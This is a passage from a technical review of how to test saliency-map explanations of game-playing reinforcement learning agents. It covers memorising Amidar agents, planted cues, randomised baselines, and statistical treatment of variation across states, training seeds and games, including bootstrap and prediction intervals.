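With noise sensitivity, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were close in normal play, which would be reasonable evidence for the claim if we had only the recorded game. But the relationship largely disappeared when the researchers edited the game to set the distance themselves, so something else that changes with distance, such as the part of the board, probably caused it. Judging from the p-values, the edited games gave only about a hundred observations for each of enemies 2 to 5, so each coefficient could be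 off by about 0.2. Still, the average of the four coefficients is 0.04, compared with −0.25 in normal play.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They studied only one agent in each of two games, so their evidence doesn't show how often interpretations of these maps fail. Saulières's survey, which lists 32 works on saliency maps, refers readers to their analysis.

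### An Amidar agent that no explanation fitted

A team in the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, also used Amidar, training a DQN agent that usually finished all or most of the first level (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*). It seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, sometimes turning into a side path at the last moment.

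The team wanted explanations such as "the agent went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have kept going". To produce one, their software changed the situation and checked whether the agent's action changed in a consistent way. The agent's actions did not change consistently, so the software never produced a sensible explanation. The team spent a long time looking for faults in the software before they suspected that the problem was in the agent.

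The agent's score fell sharply in every test that removed some or all of the enemies, marked some paths as already visited, or moved the player to another part of the board, even when the change made the game easier. It had memorised good actions for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for avoiding enemies.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already caused such a collapse with a small change. They filled in a single stretch of path before an Amidar game began, which left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. Its reward fell to roughly a tenth of its usual level. The agent could never have met this starting position in training, because a stretch fills in only after the player has walked along it. Tests on recorded play contain no such states, so they cannot distinguish a memorised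 route from a general skill. Jensen is an author of all three Amidar studies, so their evidence is not fully independent.

The agent's memorised actions still have causes, so Druce and colleagues go too far in calling them fundamentally unexplainable. A saliency map could correctly mark the pixels the agent uses to recognise the situation, and might even have good sufficiency. But no short rule about enemies and paths can predict what this agent will do in new situations, so a method is not at fault for failing to find one.

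Training agents differently can make them easier to explain. After training on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, a platform game with many generated levels, PPO coped with 90% of new variants and DQN with 80%.

### Planting a cue so that the right answer is known

In most games, nobody knows which pixels the agent uses. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) addressed this by adding a few pixels at the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. These pixels encoded the action that a strong agent would probably take. The researchers then trained new agents to predict the strong agent's actions, which the new agents could do well just by reading the added pixels.

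Control agents were trained the same way, except that their extra pixels were random and so useless. The controls matter because a method that always marks small, bright shapes would mark the extra pixels for both kinds of agent. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart from their play, but noise sensitivity showed a clear difference between them in all three games.

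The maps also helped non-experts. The researchers showed 31 students videos of the two Breakout agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control agent rose from 35.5% to 58.1%, though 25.8% still chose the agent that relied on the cue. Some of the gain may come from seeing the videos a second time.

A planted cue is easy to find because it stays in one place and contains all the information the agent needs. A method that finds it can detect a strong, isolated influence in that game, but may still rank a moving ball, a paddle and a wall incorrectly. The result is also qualitative, so there is no score to compare across games.

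Greydanus and colleagues also looked at games in which their agents played worse than humans. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps left the ghosts dark. This may have been accurate rather than a failure of the method, because the agents were bad at avoiding ghosts and received a reward of zero, not a penalty, when caught. In Enduro, the map marked distant mountains instead of the car ahead, and in Frostbite it marked the goal at the top of the screen instead of the next platform. The researchers did not test these readings. They could have tested the one for Ms. Pac-Man by moving a ghost and checking whether the agent changed direction.

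Explanations of strong agents need such checks too. The maps in Space Invaders often marked the area above the agent's ship, and Greydanus and colleagues suggested that the agent might be checking whether a shield protected it. *Toybox* describes tests of shield use with a different agent, and none of them appeared to change that agent's preferred positions.

In Pong, maps for PPO agents mark the right objects, the ball and both paddles, but do not show what the agent uses each of them for. In the standard game the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height, and agents learn to use that paddle as a substitute for the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* describes an edit that exposes this by making the opponent stand still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This should make the game no harder, yet changes of this kind lower the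 agent's performance.

### Training different agents in the same game

The VisionMask comparison used different types of agent in different games, so it could not separate the effect of the agent type from the effect of the game. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2025, covers four learning algorithms in each of four games, with ten training runs for each combination. The researchers calculated how much of each agent's saliency fell on each labelled object, averaged over the same 50 inputs.

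The algorithms produced clearly different profiles in every game. On a scale from 0 (no separation between algorithms) to 1 (complete separation), they scored 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. Readers may therefore learn little about one agent from a method's maps for another agent in the same game.

In Breakout, DQN and its variant QR-DQN ended training with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. The researchers tested whether this mattered by changing the bricks' colour. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO played almost as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above it, which cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent.

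This is good evidence that the maps showed a real difference. All the agents faced the same unfamiliar colours, so the new colours alone do not explain the collapse. Skill does not explain it either, because QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game. Part of the cause was the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. With larger buffers, the share of saliency on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with the new colours, although the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

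The same test revealed a probable fault in the smoothed gradient, which put more weight on the bricks for A2C and PPO than the three other methods did, although those agents hardly reacted to the colour change. The researchers suspect that the method's noise lets saliency spread from the ball or the score display into the wall. They ran the recolouring test only in Breakout, so the differences in the other three games have not been checked against the agents' behaviour in a comparable way.

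The study also includes a version of Pong with a second ball that never affects the points. The trained agents' maps still gave this ball some weight. The researchers then put agents in situations where they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly chose the ball that affected the points, but sometimes went for the other one. The weight on the second ball therefore reflected a useless habit the agents had learned, not a mistake by the explanation method.

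### Comparing a trained network with a randomised one

Huber and colleagues replaced an agent's learned weights with random ones to see whether its saliency maps changed. Afifi's *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (July 2026), a study of delivery routes, uses randomised networks as a baseline for a faithfulness score. Like a game-playing agent, the routing network chooses one action after another, in this case which customer to visit next.

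Afifi altered the data for the customer that the explanation ranked most important and counted how often the network's choice changed. The last two columns show how much the log-probability of the original choice fell on average.

| Network type | Choice changed, trained | Choice changed, randomised | Ratio | Fall, trained | Fall, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47% | 27% | 1.7 | 6.18 | 0.01 |
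| Graph | 49% | 12% | 4.2 | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| Graph with specialised subnetworks | 47% | 14% | 3.5 | 7.28 | −0.40 |

The trained networks' explanation scores are within two points of each other. But even with random weights, the attention network's choice changes in 27% of cases. Afifi concludes that part of this network's saliency comes from its design, not from what it learned.

The ratio of 1.7 may instead reflect how readily an untrained attention network switches between near-ties. In the randomised attention network, the alteration hardly affected the probability of the original choice, so the changes were probably between options that were almost tied. In the trained one, the log-probability of the original choice fell by 6.18, making it nearly 500 times less likely. Measured by log-probability, the attention network also passes easily.

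Comparisons across games could have the same problem if researchers use a different type of network in each game.

### A console whose workings are fully known

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (June 2026) takes the idea of a known answer further by rebuilding the Atari 2600 in software twice, so that gradient-based methods can trace each pixel back through the machine to the program and the joystick. Both versions exactly matched the memory and screen of a reference emulator in all 64 supported games.

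One experiment on Space Invaders measured how the joystick affects the screen. The joystick moves the player's cannon, but an ordinary gradient was zero everywhere because the machine stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which a tiny change in the input does not alter. A saliency map based on this gradient would wrongly show the joystick as having no effect. Replacing the jump between positions with a smooth transition put the whole gradient for "right" on the cannon. The reverse calculation also gave the correct controls, with values of +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and zero for up and down.

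Here the fault clearly lies with the method, because the correct answer is known from the machine's design. So far the researchers have done only this qualitative study. They do not rank explanation methods or examine a trained agent, and knowing how the console turns joystick movements into pixels does not explain how an agent uses those pixels to choose its movements. One way to close this gap would be to add a simple hand-written agent whose rule is also known.

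### What to check when a method scores badly in one game

These experiments suggest an order for tracing a low score, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. **Random baseline.** Score random maps that hide as much of the screen as the method's maps do. If the method is well above them, the score may be low only because of the game's scale. If it is no better than random, continue.
2. **The agent's competence.** Compare its points with those of random play and of a good player. Then make a few small edits to the game, such as removing an enemy. The Amidar agent passed the first check and failed the second. If the agent collapses, it may have no general rule for the method to find.
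3. **The fill.** Repeat the test with at least two other fills, and redraw the maps if the method uses a fill too. If the method then beats the random baseline, the mismatch between map and test was probably to blame.
4. **A second agent.** Train another agent in the same game, first with a new seed and then with a different algorithm. If the score recovers, the problem lies with the original agent or with how the method handles that type of agent. A single extra run can also differ by chance: in Afifi's study, separately trained copies of a network agreed on the most important customer only about half the time.
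5. **A planted cue.** Train one agent with a useful cue and another with a random one. Scramble the useful cue to confirm that the agent relies on it, then draw the maps. If the method misses the cue, the method or its settings are at fault in this game. If it finds the cue, the original objects may be harder to detect, or the agent may use them in a way that the test does not capture.

Huber and colleagues found low scores in Frostbite when noise was the fill. The third check is enough to find a likely cause, because redrawing the maps helped even though the agent was just as weak. The cause of SARFA's low agreement in Super Mario Bros is harder to find without a random baseline or a second agent.

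## How much of the spread is noise: states, training runs and games

Training a second agent can help explain a low score, because the first agent's score may be partly luck. The same is true of every score in a results table, which would have been somewhat different with other recorded states or another training seed, and very different in another game. An average over games mixes all three kinds of variation.

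### Two questions about the same six scores

In the VisionMask comparison, SARFA's action agreement ranged from 16.9% to 97.6% over six games, with a mean of 51%. The standard error is the usual estimate of how far this mean could be from the one that other games and agents would have given. It is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number, which here is 30/√6, or about 12 points.

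The standard deviation of 30 points measures how much SARFA's agreement varies from game to game. Testing 24 similar games instead of six would reduce the standard error to about 6 points, but the standard deviation would stay near 30, because testing SARFA in more games does not make it more consistent.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers often report the uncertainty in an average when readers need to know how much individual results vary. A narrow band around the average can then make a method look dependable, when the band may be narrow only because the study was large.

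### Three sources of variation in one average

Suppose researchers test a method in G games, with R training runs per game and N independent states per run. If every game has the same number of runs and states, the variance of the overall mean is:

variance of the mean = (game variance / G) + (run variance / GR) + (state variance / GRN)

Game variance measures how much the method's long-run average differs between games. Run variance measures how much that average differs between agents trained in the same game with the same settings. State variance measures how much the method's results differ between single states for one agent. The standard error is the square root of the total.

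Suppose the standard deviation is 0.30 between games, 0.10 between runs and 0.40 between states, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The value for games is about the same as the spread in SARFA's scores, although that spread also includes differences between agents. The value for runs is a guess. The value for states is the standard deviation of action agreement for an agent that agrees in 80% of states, √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40.

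| Games | Runs per game | States per run | Game term | Run term | State term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.00004 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.000004 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0225 | 0.00025 | 0.000004 | 0.151 |
| 16 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | 0.079 |
| 40 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0023 | 0.00025 | 0.000004 | 0.050 |

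In the first row, differences between games account for 90% of the variance and differences between states for less than 0.2%. Using ten times as many states doesn't visibly change the standard error, while using four times as many games halves it. The designs in the third and fifth rows both use 40 trained agents, but training one agent in each of 40 games gives a standard error a third as large as training ten in each of four games.

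This holds only if the question is about games in general and the tested games represent the others. Someone who cares only about these four games can drop the game term. The standard error in the first row then falls to 0.05, nearly all of it from runs, and ten runs per game would cut it to 0.016. For a single game's score, the run term matters most, and with one agent the standard error is 0.10 however many states the researchers record.

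### Why 1,000 frames are not 1,000 observations

The formula requires independent states, which neighbouring frames are not. A common approximation assumes that the correlation between two scores is ρ for neighbouring states, ρ² for states two steps apart, and so on. The number of independent states that N consecutive ones are worth is then about:

effective N = N × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

If ρ is 0.95, an invented but plausible value, 1,000 consecutive frames give as much information as about 26 independent ones. The part of a game's standard error that comes from states then rises from 0.013 to 0.08, almost as much as the run-to-run difference in the example. Recording every fiftieth frame instead would make 1,000 states as informative as about 860 independent ones. It would also cover more episodes, without requiring extra maps.

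State noise can matter far more for insertion scores than for action agreement. In Space Invaders, Huber and colleagues found standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.2 for single states, while the redrawn maps beat the random map by 0.13 and 0.15. Even with 1,000 independent states, each mean would have a standard error of 0.11 to 0.13. With the equivalent of 26 states, the standard error would be about 0.7 to 0.8.

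The comparison may be more precise than that, because all the methods explained the same states. When every method scores high in one state and low in another, subtracting their scores state by state removes the variation they share. Researchers should therefore calculate the standard error of the difference, which requires scores for each state, not just two published means.

Some explanation methods add noise of their own. RISE and LIME both use random patterns, so a second map of the same state can differ from the first. Drawing a few maps twice would show how large this effect is.

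### One agent per game

Each game's score can be written as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the game + effect of the run + leftover state noise

With one agent per game, the effect of the game can't be separated from the effect of the training run. SARFA's spread of 30 points fits a standard deviation of 28 points between games and 10 between runs as well as it fits the reverse. Adding more games with one agent each would not separate the two effects.

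The standard error of the overall mean is still valid despite this problem, because the observed spread between games already includes the run effects. However, the results don't support any statement about a particular game, such as "SARFA fails in Super Mario Bros".

Two agents per game are enough to begin separating the effects. If a method scores 40% with one agent and 50% with the other, the estimated run variance in that game is half the squared difference, or 50, which gives a standard deviation of about 7 points. Averaging the variance estimates over games gives a better estimate, but still a rough one. With six games and two agents in each, the true standard deviation could easily be twice the estimate or two-thirds of it. The estimate reflects run variance alone only if both agents share the same learning algorithm and settings. Otherwise it also includes differences like those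 between PPO and DQN agents.

### What few training runs did to published rankings

Researchers who build game-playing agents faced this problem earlier, in their agents' scores. Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) warned in *Let's Play Again* that the choice of which seeds to report can bias a comparison. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) measured how much published results depended on luck, and much of the current practice comes from their study.

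Agarwal and colleagues trained agents with each of five published algorithms 100 times per game on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, in which agents learn from only two to three hours of play. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs per game. For each algorithm, Agarwal and colleagues randomly drew as many of the 100 runs as the original paper had used and recalculated the median score over games, repeating this 100,000 times. The resulting medians show the range that each team could have published.

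The medians ranged widely, and some published ones were far from the typical value. The published figures put the algorithm OTR ahead of DER, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better. Even with two separate draws of 100 runs of the same algorithm, the medians could differ by 20%. With the median, it took about 25 runs to detect a real improvement of 25% and about 100 to detect one of 10%. The interquartile mean required fewer runs.

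A ranking can also be wrong because the algorithms were scored differently, which more runs would not correct. The paper on an algorithm called CURL reported the best of ten evaluations during training, but the score it was compared with, for an algorithm called DER, was not picked this way. When both were scored the same way, DER came out far ahead of CURL.

The problem also appeared outside Atari. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that one algorithm reported to improve on an earlier one had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating it in a randomly chosen game.

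Publishing the seed does not remove the uncertainty either. When DER was trained 100 times, then again with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores had little correlation, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. Anyone who wants to check an explanation of a particular agent therefore needs that agent's saved weights.

### The stratified bootstrap, and what explanation scores need

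Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval with every average and calculating it by stratified bootstrap. A bootstrap uses the available runs to represent all the runs that might have happened. For each game, the researcher randomly draws as many runs as that game has, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. The bootstrap is "stratified" because the researcher samples each game's runs separately. The researcher then recalculates the average over games, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

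In their tests, this worked well for the median and interquartile mean with as few as ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow. Intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and in many games they were still too narrow with 30. A shortage of runs therefore affects per-game results most, because an average over 26 games can draw on the runs from all of them.

All of this concerned points scored by agents. The same procedure does not work unchanged for a typical comparison of explanation methods, which has one agent per game and therefore only one run per game to draw. Every repetition gives the same average, so SARFA's 95% interval would run from 51.0% to 51.0%.

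For studies with only one or two runs per game, Agarwal and colleagues suggest drawing the games at random as well. Doing this with SARFA's six scores gives an interval from about 30% to 74%. The interval is somewhat too narrow because six games are few to draw from, but it gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. It reflects how the result might vary with other sets of games, not with new agents in the same six.

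A version suited to explanation scores would follow the levels at which the data vary:

1. Draw the games with replacement if the claim is about games in general. Otherwise keep them all.
2. Within each game, draw agents with replacement.
3. For each agent, draw whole episodes, not single states, so that neighbouring frames stay together.
4. Score every method and the random map on the same draw, and take the differences.
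5. Repeat several thousand times and report the middle 95%.

The random map needs a fresh score for each agent, since a baseline from one seed may not fit another.

Training several agents per game is less work than it first appears, because researchers can test every explanation method on the same agents, whereas comparing learning algorithms requires a new set of agents for each one. Five agents per game, trained once and made public, would be enough for every later method. Researchers might be tempted to explain only the best of the five, which would bring back the bias that Clary and colleagues warned about.

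### Runs that fail

A mean and a standard deviation describe a set of runs well if the scores form a bell-shaped (normal) curve. Tanaka and Mahmood checked whether scores do so on 59 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or swinging up a pendulum. They trained 100 agents on each task with each of two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. A standard test found significant evidence against a normal curve in about 68% of cases. These distributions were often lopsided or had two separate peaks.

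On the pendulum task, about 30% of the PPO agents failed, with scores near zero, and a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. In a simplified example where 70% of agents score 800 and 30% score 0, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so the band runs from 193 to 927. It leaves out every failed agent and is centred on a score that no agent had. Whenever the scores form two tight groups of unequal size, this band misses the smaller one.

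Tanaka and Mahmood propose a percentile range instead:

percentile range = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Where they could not work out the possible limits, they used the highest and lowest scores observed. In the simplified example, with a maximum of 1,000, the range is 80%, which makes it clear that the agents' scores differ widely. Unlike a standard error, the range does not shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows.

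A small range can also mean that all the agents failed. To limit this problem, Tanaka and Mahmood left out 27 of 48 tasks when they compared the average range of four algorithms. On the remaining 21 tasks, the average range was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, and 12% and 18% for two algorithms that plan ahead with a learned model. Tanaka and Mahmood consider 5% a reasonable target, which none of the four algorithms reached.

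They also trained 100 DQN and 100 Rainbow agents on each of five Atari games. The table gives averages across the five games, calculated over all of training.

| | DQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 11.1% | 48.8% |
| Median | 23.2% | 56.7% |
| 95th percentile | 28.4% | 63.2% |
| Percentile range | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Standard deviation | 5.3% | 4.3% |

Both algorithms vary considerably from run to run, and the ranges are even wider over the last 500,000 steps, at 24% and 21%. Yet on average even a poor Rainbow run beats a good DQN run, so a few runs would usually be enough to tell which is better. Studies need more runs to detect smaller differences. Variation between seeds is unlikely to explain VisionMask's 79-point lead over SARFA in Super Mario Bros, but it could explain the half-point lead in Highway.

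With five runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles are roughly the lowest and highest scores, so researchers might as well show all five scores. Five runs can still miss a common failure. If 30% of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 17% with five runs and 70% with one.

Failed agents could produce unusually high explanation scores. An agent that has collapsed into always pressing the same button chooses the same action however its input is masked, so its action agreement is 100% even for a random map. This is another reason to report each agent's game score beside its explanation score.

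### Do agents with different seeds get different explanations?

A few studies of explanations have trained several agents per game. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained five PPO agents, identical except for the seed, in each of six Atari games. They drew each agent's noise sensitivity maps for the same 100 images per game and compared the maps in pairs. The average correlation was 0.924, which suggests that the seed made little difference to the maps.

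The reported figure is 0.924 ± 0.001, averaged over 6,000 correlations. These correlations are not independent, because five maps of one image give ten pairs, all images in a game come from one agent's play, and only 30 agents lie behind the 6,000 values. The true uncertainty must therefore be larger. If the 0.001 is a standard error, single correlations typically differed from the average by about 0.08, so the seeds did not matter equally everywhere. An average over six games cannot show where they mattered most.

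Part of the similarity may also come from the images. Even untrained networks produced maps that correlated slightly with where human players looked (0.17, compared with 0.32 after training), because they already react to conspicuous objects. Comparing the maps of untrained networks with different seeds would show how much of the 0.924 similarity comes from training.

Changing how much weight agents gave to future points changed what they used in Breakout. Agents with a moderately long horizon mainly used the ball, while those with a very long one relied mostly on the number of lives left. Agents from different public collections often differ in settings like this as well as in their seeds.

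*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a sounder unit of analysis because it counts each of its 40 agents per game as one observation. It found a clear separation between algorithms, so agents that differed only in their seed had more similar profiles than agents trained with different algorithms.

The same study suggests that run variance can't be assumed to be the same for all tasks. A simulated human arm trained to press buttons scored 76.4 ± 0.25 when the buttons stayed in place and −4.5 ± 12.0 when they moved. If these are standard deviations over agents, as elsewhere in the study, the standard deviation was almost fifty times as large when the buttons moved.

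Explanations can differ between networks that behave identically. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate the best strategy in a taxi game. The taxi must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They proved that 82 of the networks behave identically, using software that checks every situation an agent can reach. They then used gradients to rank each network's ten inputs by importance.

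The rankings often differed. The researchers list 21 networks that share a ranking with at least one other, and these alone have nine different rankings. The differences are modest, though. All 21 have the same four inputs at the top (whether the game is over, the fuel, and the taxi's two coordinates), and their rankings differ mainly in order.

These rankings may still be faithful, because each describes a different network, and the networks can rely on different inputs while taking the same actions. When Gross and colleagues tested five of the networks with seven jobs to complete instead of five, one always succeeded, two always failed, and the other two succeeded 94% and 18% of the time.

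Tests with masks also put agents in situations they never met in training, so two agents that play identically on normal screens may react differently to half-covered ones and get different faithfulness scores. Equal game scores across training runs are therefore not evidence that explanation scores vary little between runs.

None of these studies gives a faithfulness score for each of several agents in the same game, so the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.10 in the worked example has to be a guess. Explanations looked more consistent in the Atari study, which compared whole maps, than in Afifi's delivery networks, whose copies often disagreed about the most important customer. Comparing whole maps can miss this kind of disagreement, because a correlation can stay high while the top item changes.

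### Equally accurate models on two datasets

The closest measurement of this kind comes from outside games. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models to predict California house prices and another 85 of the same types to predict red wine quality. They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best, then explained each with LIME and with SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the inputs.

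Their main score is the rank correlation between the importance of each input and how far the prediction moves when that input changes. Random importance values score about 0.

| | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| Models kept | 16 | 27 |
| SHAP, mean | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| SHAP, lowest to highest model | 0.58 to 0.66 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| LIME, mean | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The worst model for house prices scores well above the best one for wine. If we treat each dataset as a game and each model as a training run, this matches the worked example, where most of the spread is between tasks. The gap between methods also varies by dataset, as it does by game in the per-game tables. LIME leads SHAP by 0.09 on house prices but only 0.02 on wine.

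Spieker and colleagues also looked at pairs of models for which SHAP ranked different inputs as most important. In 76% of these cases for house prices and 66% for wine, the models' sensitivities did not differ in the way the explanations implied. Some of the variation between models therefore seems to come from the explanation method, unlike in the taxi game, where the networks themselves differed.

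Two datasets are too few to show how much faithfulness varies across datasets in general. The house-price models also all belong to one family, which probably makes them more alike than models from several families would be. And models that learn from a fixed set of examples vary less between training runs than agents that learn by trial and error. Tanaka and Mahmood's 5% target is the largest percentile range they found in ordinary supervised learning, while the average for PPO was 29%. Training runs could therefore account for more of the spread in games than in these two datasets.

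## What a fixed set of games can say about other games

Results from two datasets are weak evidence about a third, and comparisons based on four or six games are likewise weak evidence about other games. How much this matters depends on what the researchers want to claim.

### Two readings of one results table

Some readers care only about the games in the table. For example, a studio that runs agents in six games wants to know which method to use in those six. Differences between the games then add no sampling error, because no other games could have been in the sample, but the conclusion applies only to those six. Statisticians call the games a fixed effect in this case.

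Researchers more often want to say that a method works for game-playing agents in general. The six games then represent a wider class, and each game counts as one observation, however many states it supplied. This makes the games a random effect, and how the researchers chose them matters.

In the comparison by Zuo and colleagues, VisionMask's action agreement is on average 45.5 points higher than SARFA's across six games. If they had tested 1,000 independent states per game, the standard error of that average lead would be about 0.6 points for these six games and agents. For games in general, the standard error is about 13 points, because the lead varies from 0.5 points in Highway to 79 in Super Mario Bros.

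In an intermediate case, the wider class is a finite list, such as the 57 Atari games that many researchers use. The sampling variance from a random selection of n games is then multiplied by 1 − n/57. This lowers the standard error by only 5% with six games and by 45% with 40, on top of the reduction from having more games. With all 57, the sampling variance is zero and the games are fixed again.

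### The same mistake with words

In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized the statistics used in experiments on language. Researchers tested a sample of people on a sample of words, but their calculations treated only the people as a sample. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) explain that the words should be treated as a sample too, because there are far too many possible words and sentences to list.

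*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment by Coleman that Clark used. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One researcher picks some of each at random, tests many people and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Each result may hold up with new participants as long as the word list stays the same, yet neither is true of nouns and verbs in general. Similarly, the result of a comparison of explanation methods may hold up on new recorded states from the same games but not on other games.

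Ball and colleagues found the problem when they asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list of 20 items, using 500 random lists per condition. GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when it came after. The usual margin of error for the lower figure is about 4.4 points, but that covers only other lists with the same wording. Replacing "mango" and "peach" in the lists with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%.

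Clark's remedy combined two analyses. One, F₁, measures how consistent an effect is across people, and the other, F₂, how consistent it is across words:

min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

The result is always smaller than both F₁ and F₂, so an effect has to be strong in both. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated experiments to see how often such tests detect an effect that doesn't exist. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone produced these false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Forster and Dickinson also found Clark's test too strict when the words differ little from one another.

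Most psychologists settled on a looser rule, that F₁ and F₂ should each be significant, according to *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013). This rule still produces too many false positives when an effect varies a lot across people and words.

Some later critics thought researchers had applied Clark's correction too widely. In *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) argued that the problem and its solution were often misunderstood. In lecture slides on their work, Schuurman (2011) explains that carefully matching the words in each condition removes most of the bias, so F₁ is enough.

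Comparisons of explanation methods seem to have this kind of matching, because every method is tested on the same games. If a game is hard for all methods, its difficulty cancels out when researchers subtract one method's score from another's. But some games also suit one method better than another, and subtracting the scores doesn't remove that advantage.

Barr and colleagues make this distinction for mixed-effects models, which have largely replaced Clark's test. With games, a random intercept lets each game be easier or harder overall, and a random slope lets the gap between two methods differ from game to game. Models with only random intercepts can have extremely high false-positive rates. For VisionMask and SARFA, such a model would treat leads of 79 points and half a point as noisy measurements of one constant lead.

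### Splitting up the variation in the VisionMask table

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, keeps the data separate from the claim. A G-study estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the scores. A D-study then uses those estimates for a particular claim, which may cover a narrower range of conditions. Reynolds (2026) notes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two investigators can start from the same estimates and generalise differently. Dropping the game term from the variance formula for states, runs and games is a choice about how to generalise.

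The 36 agreement rates in the VisionMask comparison (six methods in six games) are enough for a small G-study.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some methods do better overall | 379 | 55% |
| Some games are easier for every method | 38 | 6% |
| Some methods suit some games, plus noise from agents and states | 272 | 39% |

Results here depend on the combination of method and game, and hardly at all on a game's overall difficulty. With only one agent per game, though, the effect of the combination can't be separated from luck in training.

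For a D-study, suppose someone ranks the methods by their average over six randomly chosen games. The reliability of those averages is 379 / (379 + 272/6), or 0.89, which is roughly the correlation to expect between the methods' averages on two separate sets of six games. With a single game, the reliability falls to 379 / (379 + 272), or 0.58. The table is therefore a fairly good guide to which methods do well on average, but a much poorer one to which will do well in the next game.

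Even 0.58 is too simple, because it is based on the assumption that all pairs of games are equally alike. Across the six methods, scores in Super Mario Bros have a correlation of 0.99 with scores in Enduro but −0.25 with scores in Highway.

### Predicting the score in a seventh game

A confidence interval for the mean says where the average over all games in the class might lie. Someone with a new game needs a prediction interval, which says where the score in that one game might lie:

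prediction interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, n is the number of games, and t is 2.571 for a 95% interval with six games.

| Action agreement, % | VisionMask | SARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 96.5 | 51.0 |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 30.4 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 91.8 to 101.1 | 19.1 to 82.8 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new game | 84.2 to 108.8 | −33.4 to 135.3 |

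VisionMask should reach about 84% or more in a new game. SARFA's interval covers the whole scale from 0 to 100, so its six scores give almost no information about a seventh. Testing more games would not narrow the interval much. It now extends 2.8 standard deviations either side of the mean and can never shrink below about 2, which for SARFA is still 60 points each way.

The formula can give impossible limits, above 100% or below 0%, because it assumes that the scores follow a bell-shaped curve. Agreement rates can't exceed 100%, and five of VisionMask's six scores are close to 100%. A common fix is to convert each rate p to log(p / (100 − p)), calculate the interval on that scale and convert it back. VisionMask's interval then runs from 63% to 99.9%, and SARFA's from 1% to 99.6%. So the same six scores give VisionMask a lower limit of 84% or 63%, depending on a choice of scale that few readers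 would notice.

A weaker statement does not require assuming that the scores follow a particular curve. If the new game is drawn in the same way as the six old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the seven. VisionMask therefore has a one in seven chance of scoring below its current minimum of 87.8% on the new game, and a five in seven chance (71%) of scoring between its current lowest and highest scores. At least 39 games are needed for the lowest and highest scores to form a 95% prediction interval.

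All of these calculations assume a random sample of games from the class in question. Researchers almost never choose games that way, and no formula corrects for it. Restricting the class still leaves the prediction for SARFA too imprecise to be useful. For the four games with PPO agents, the interval runs from below zero to about 80%.

### What winning every game can show

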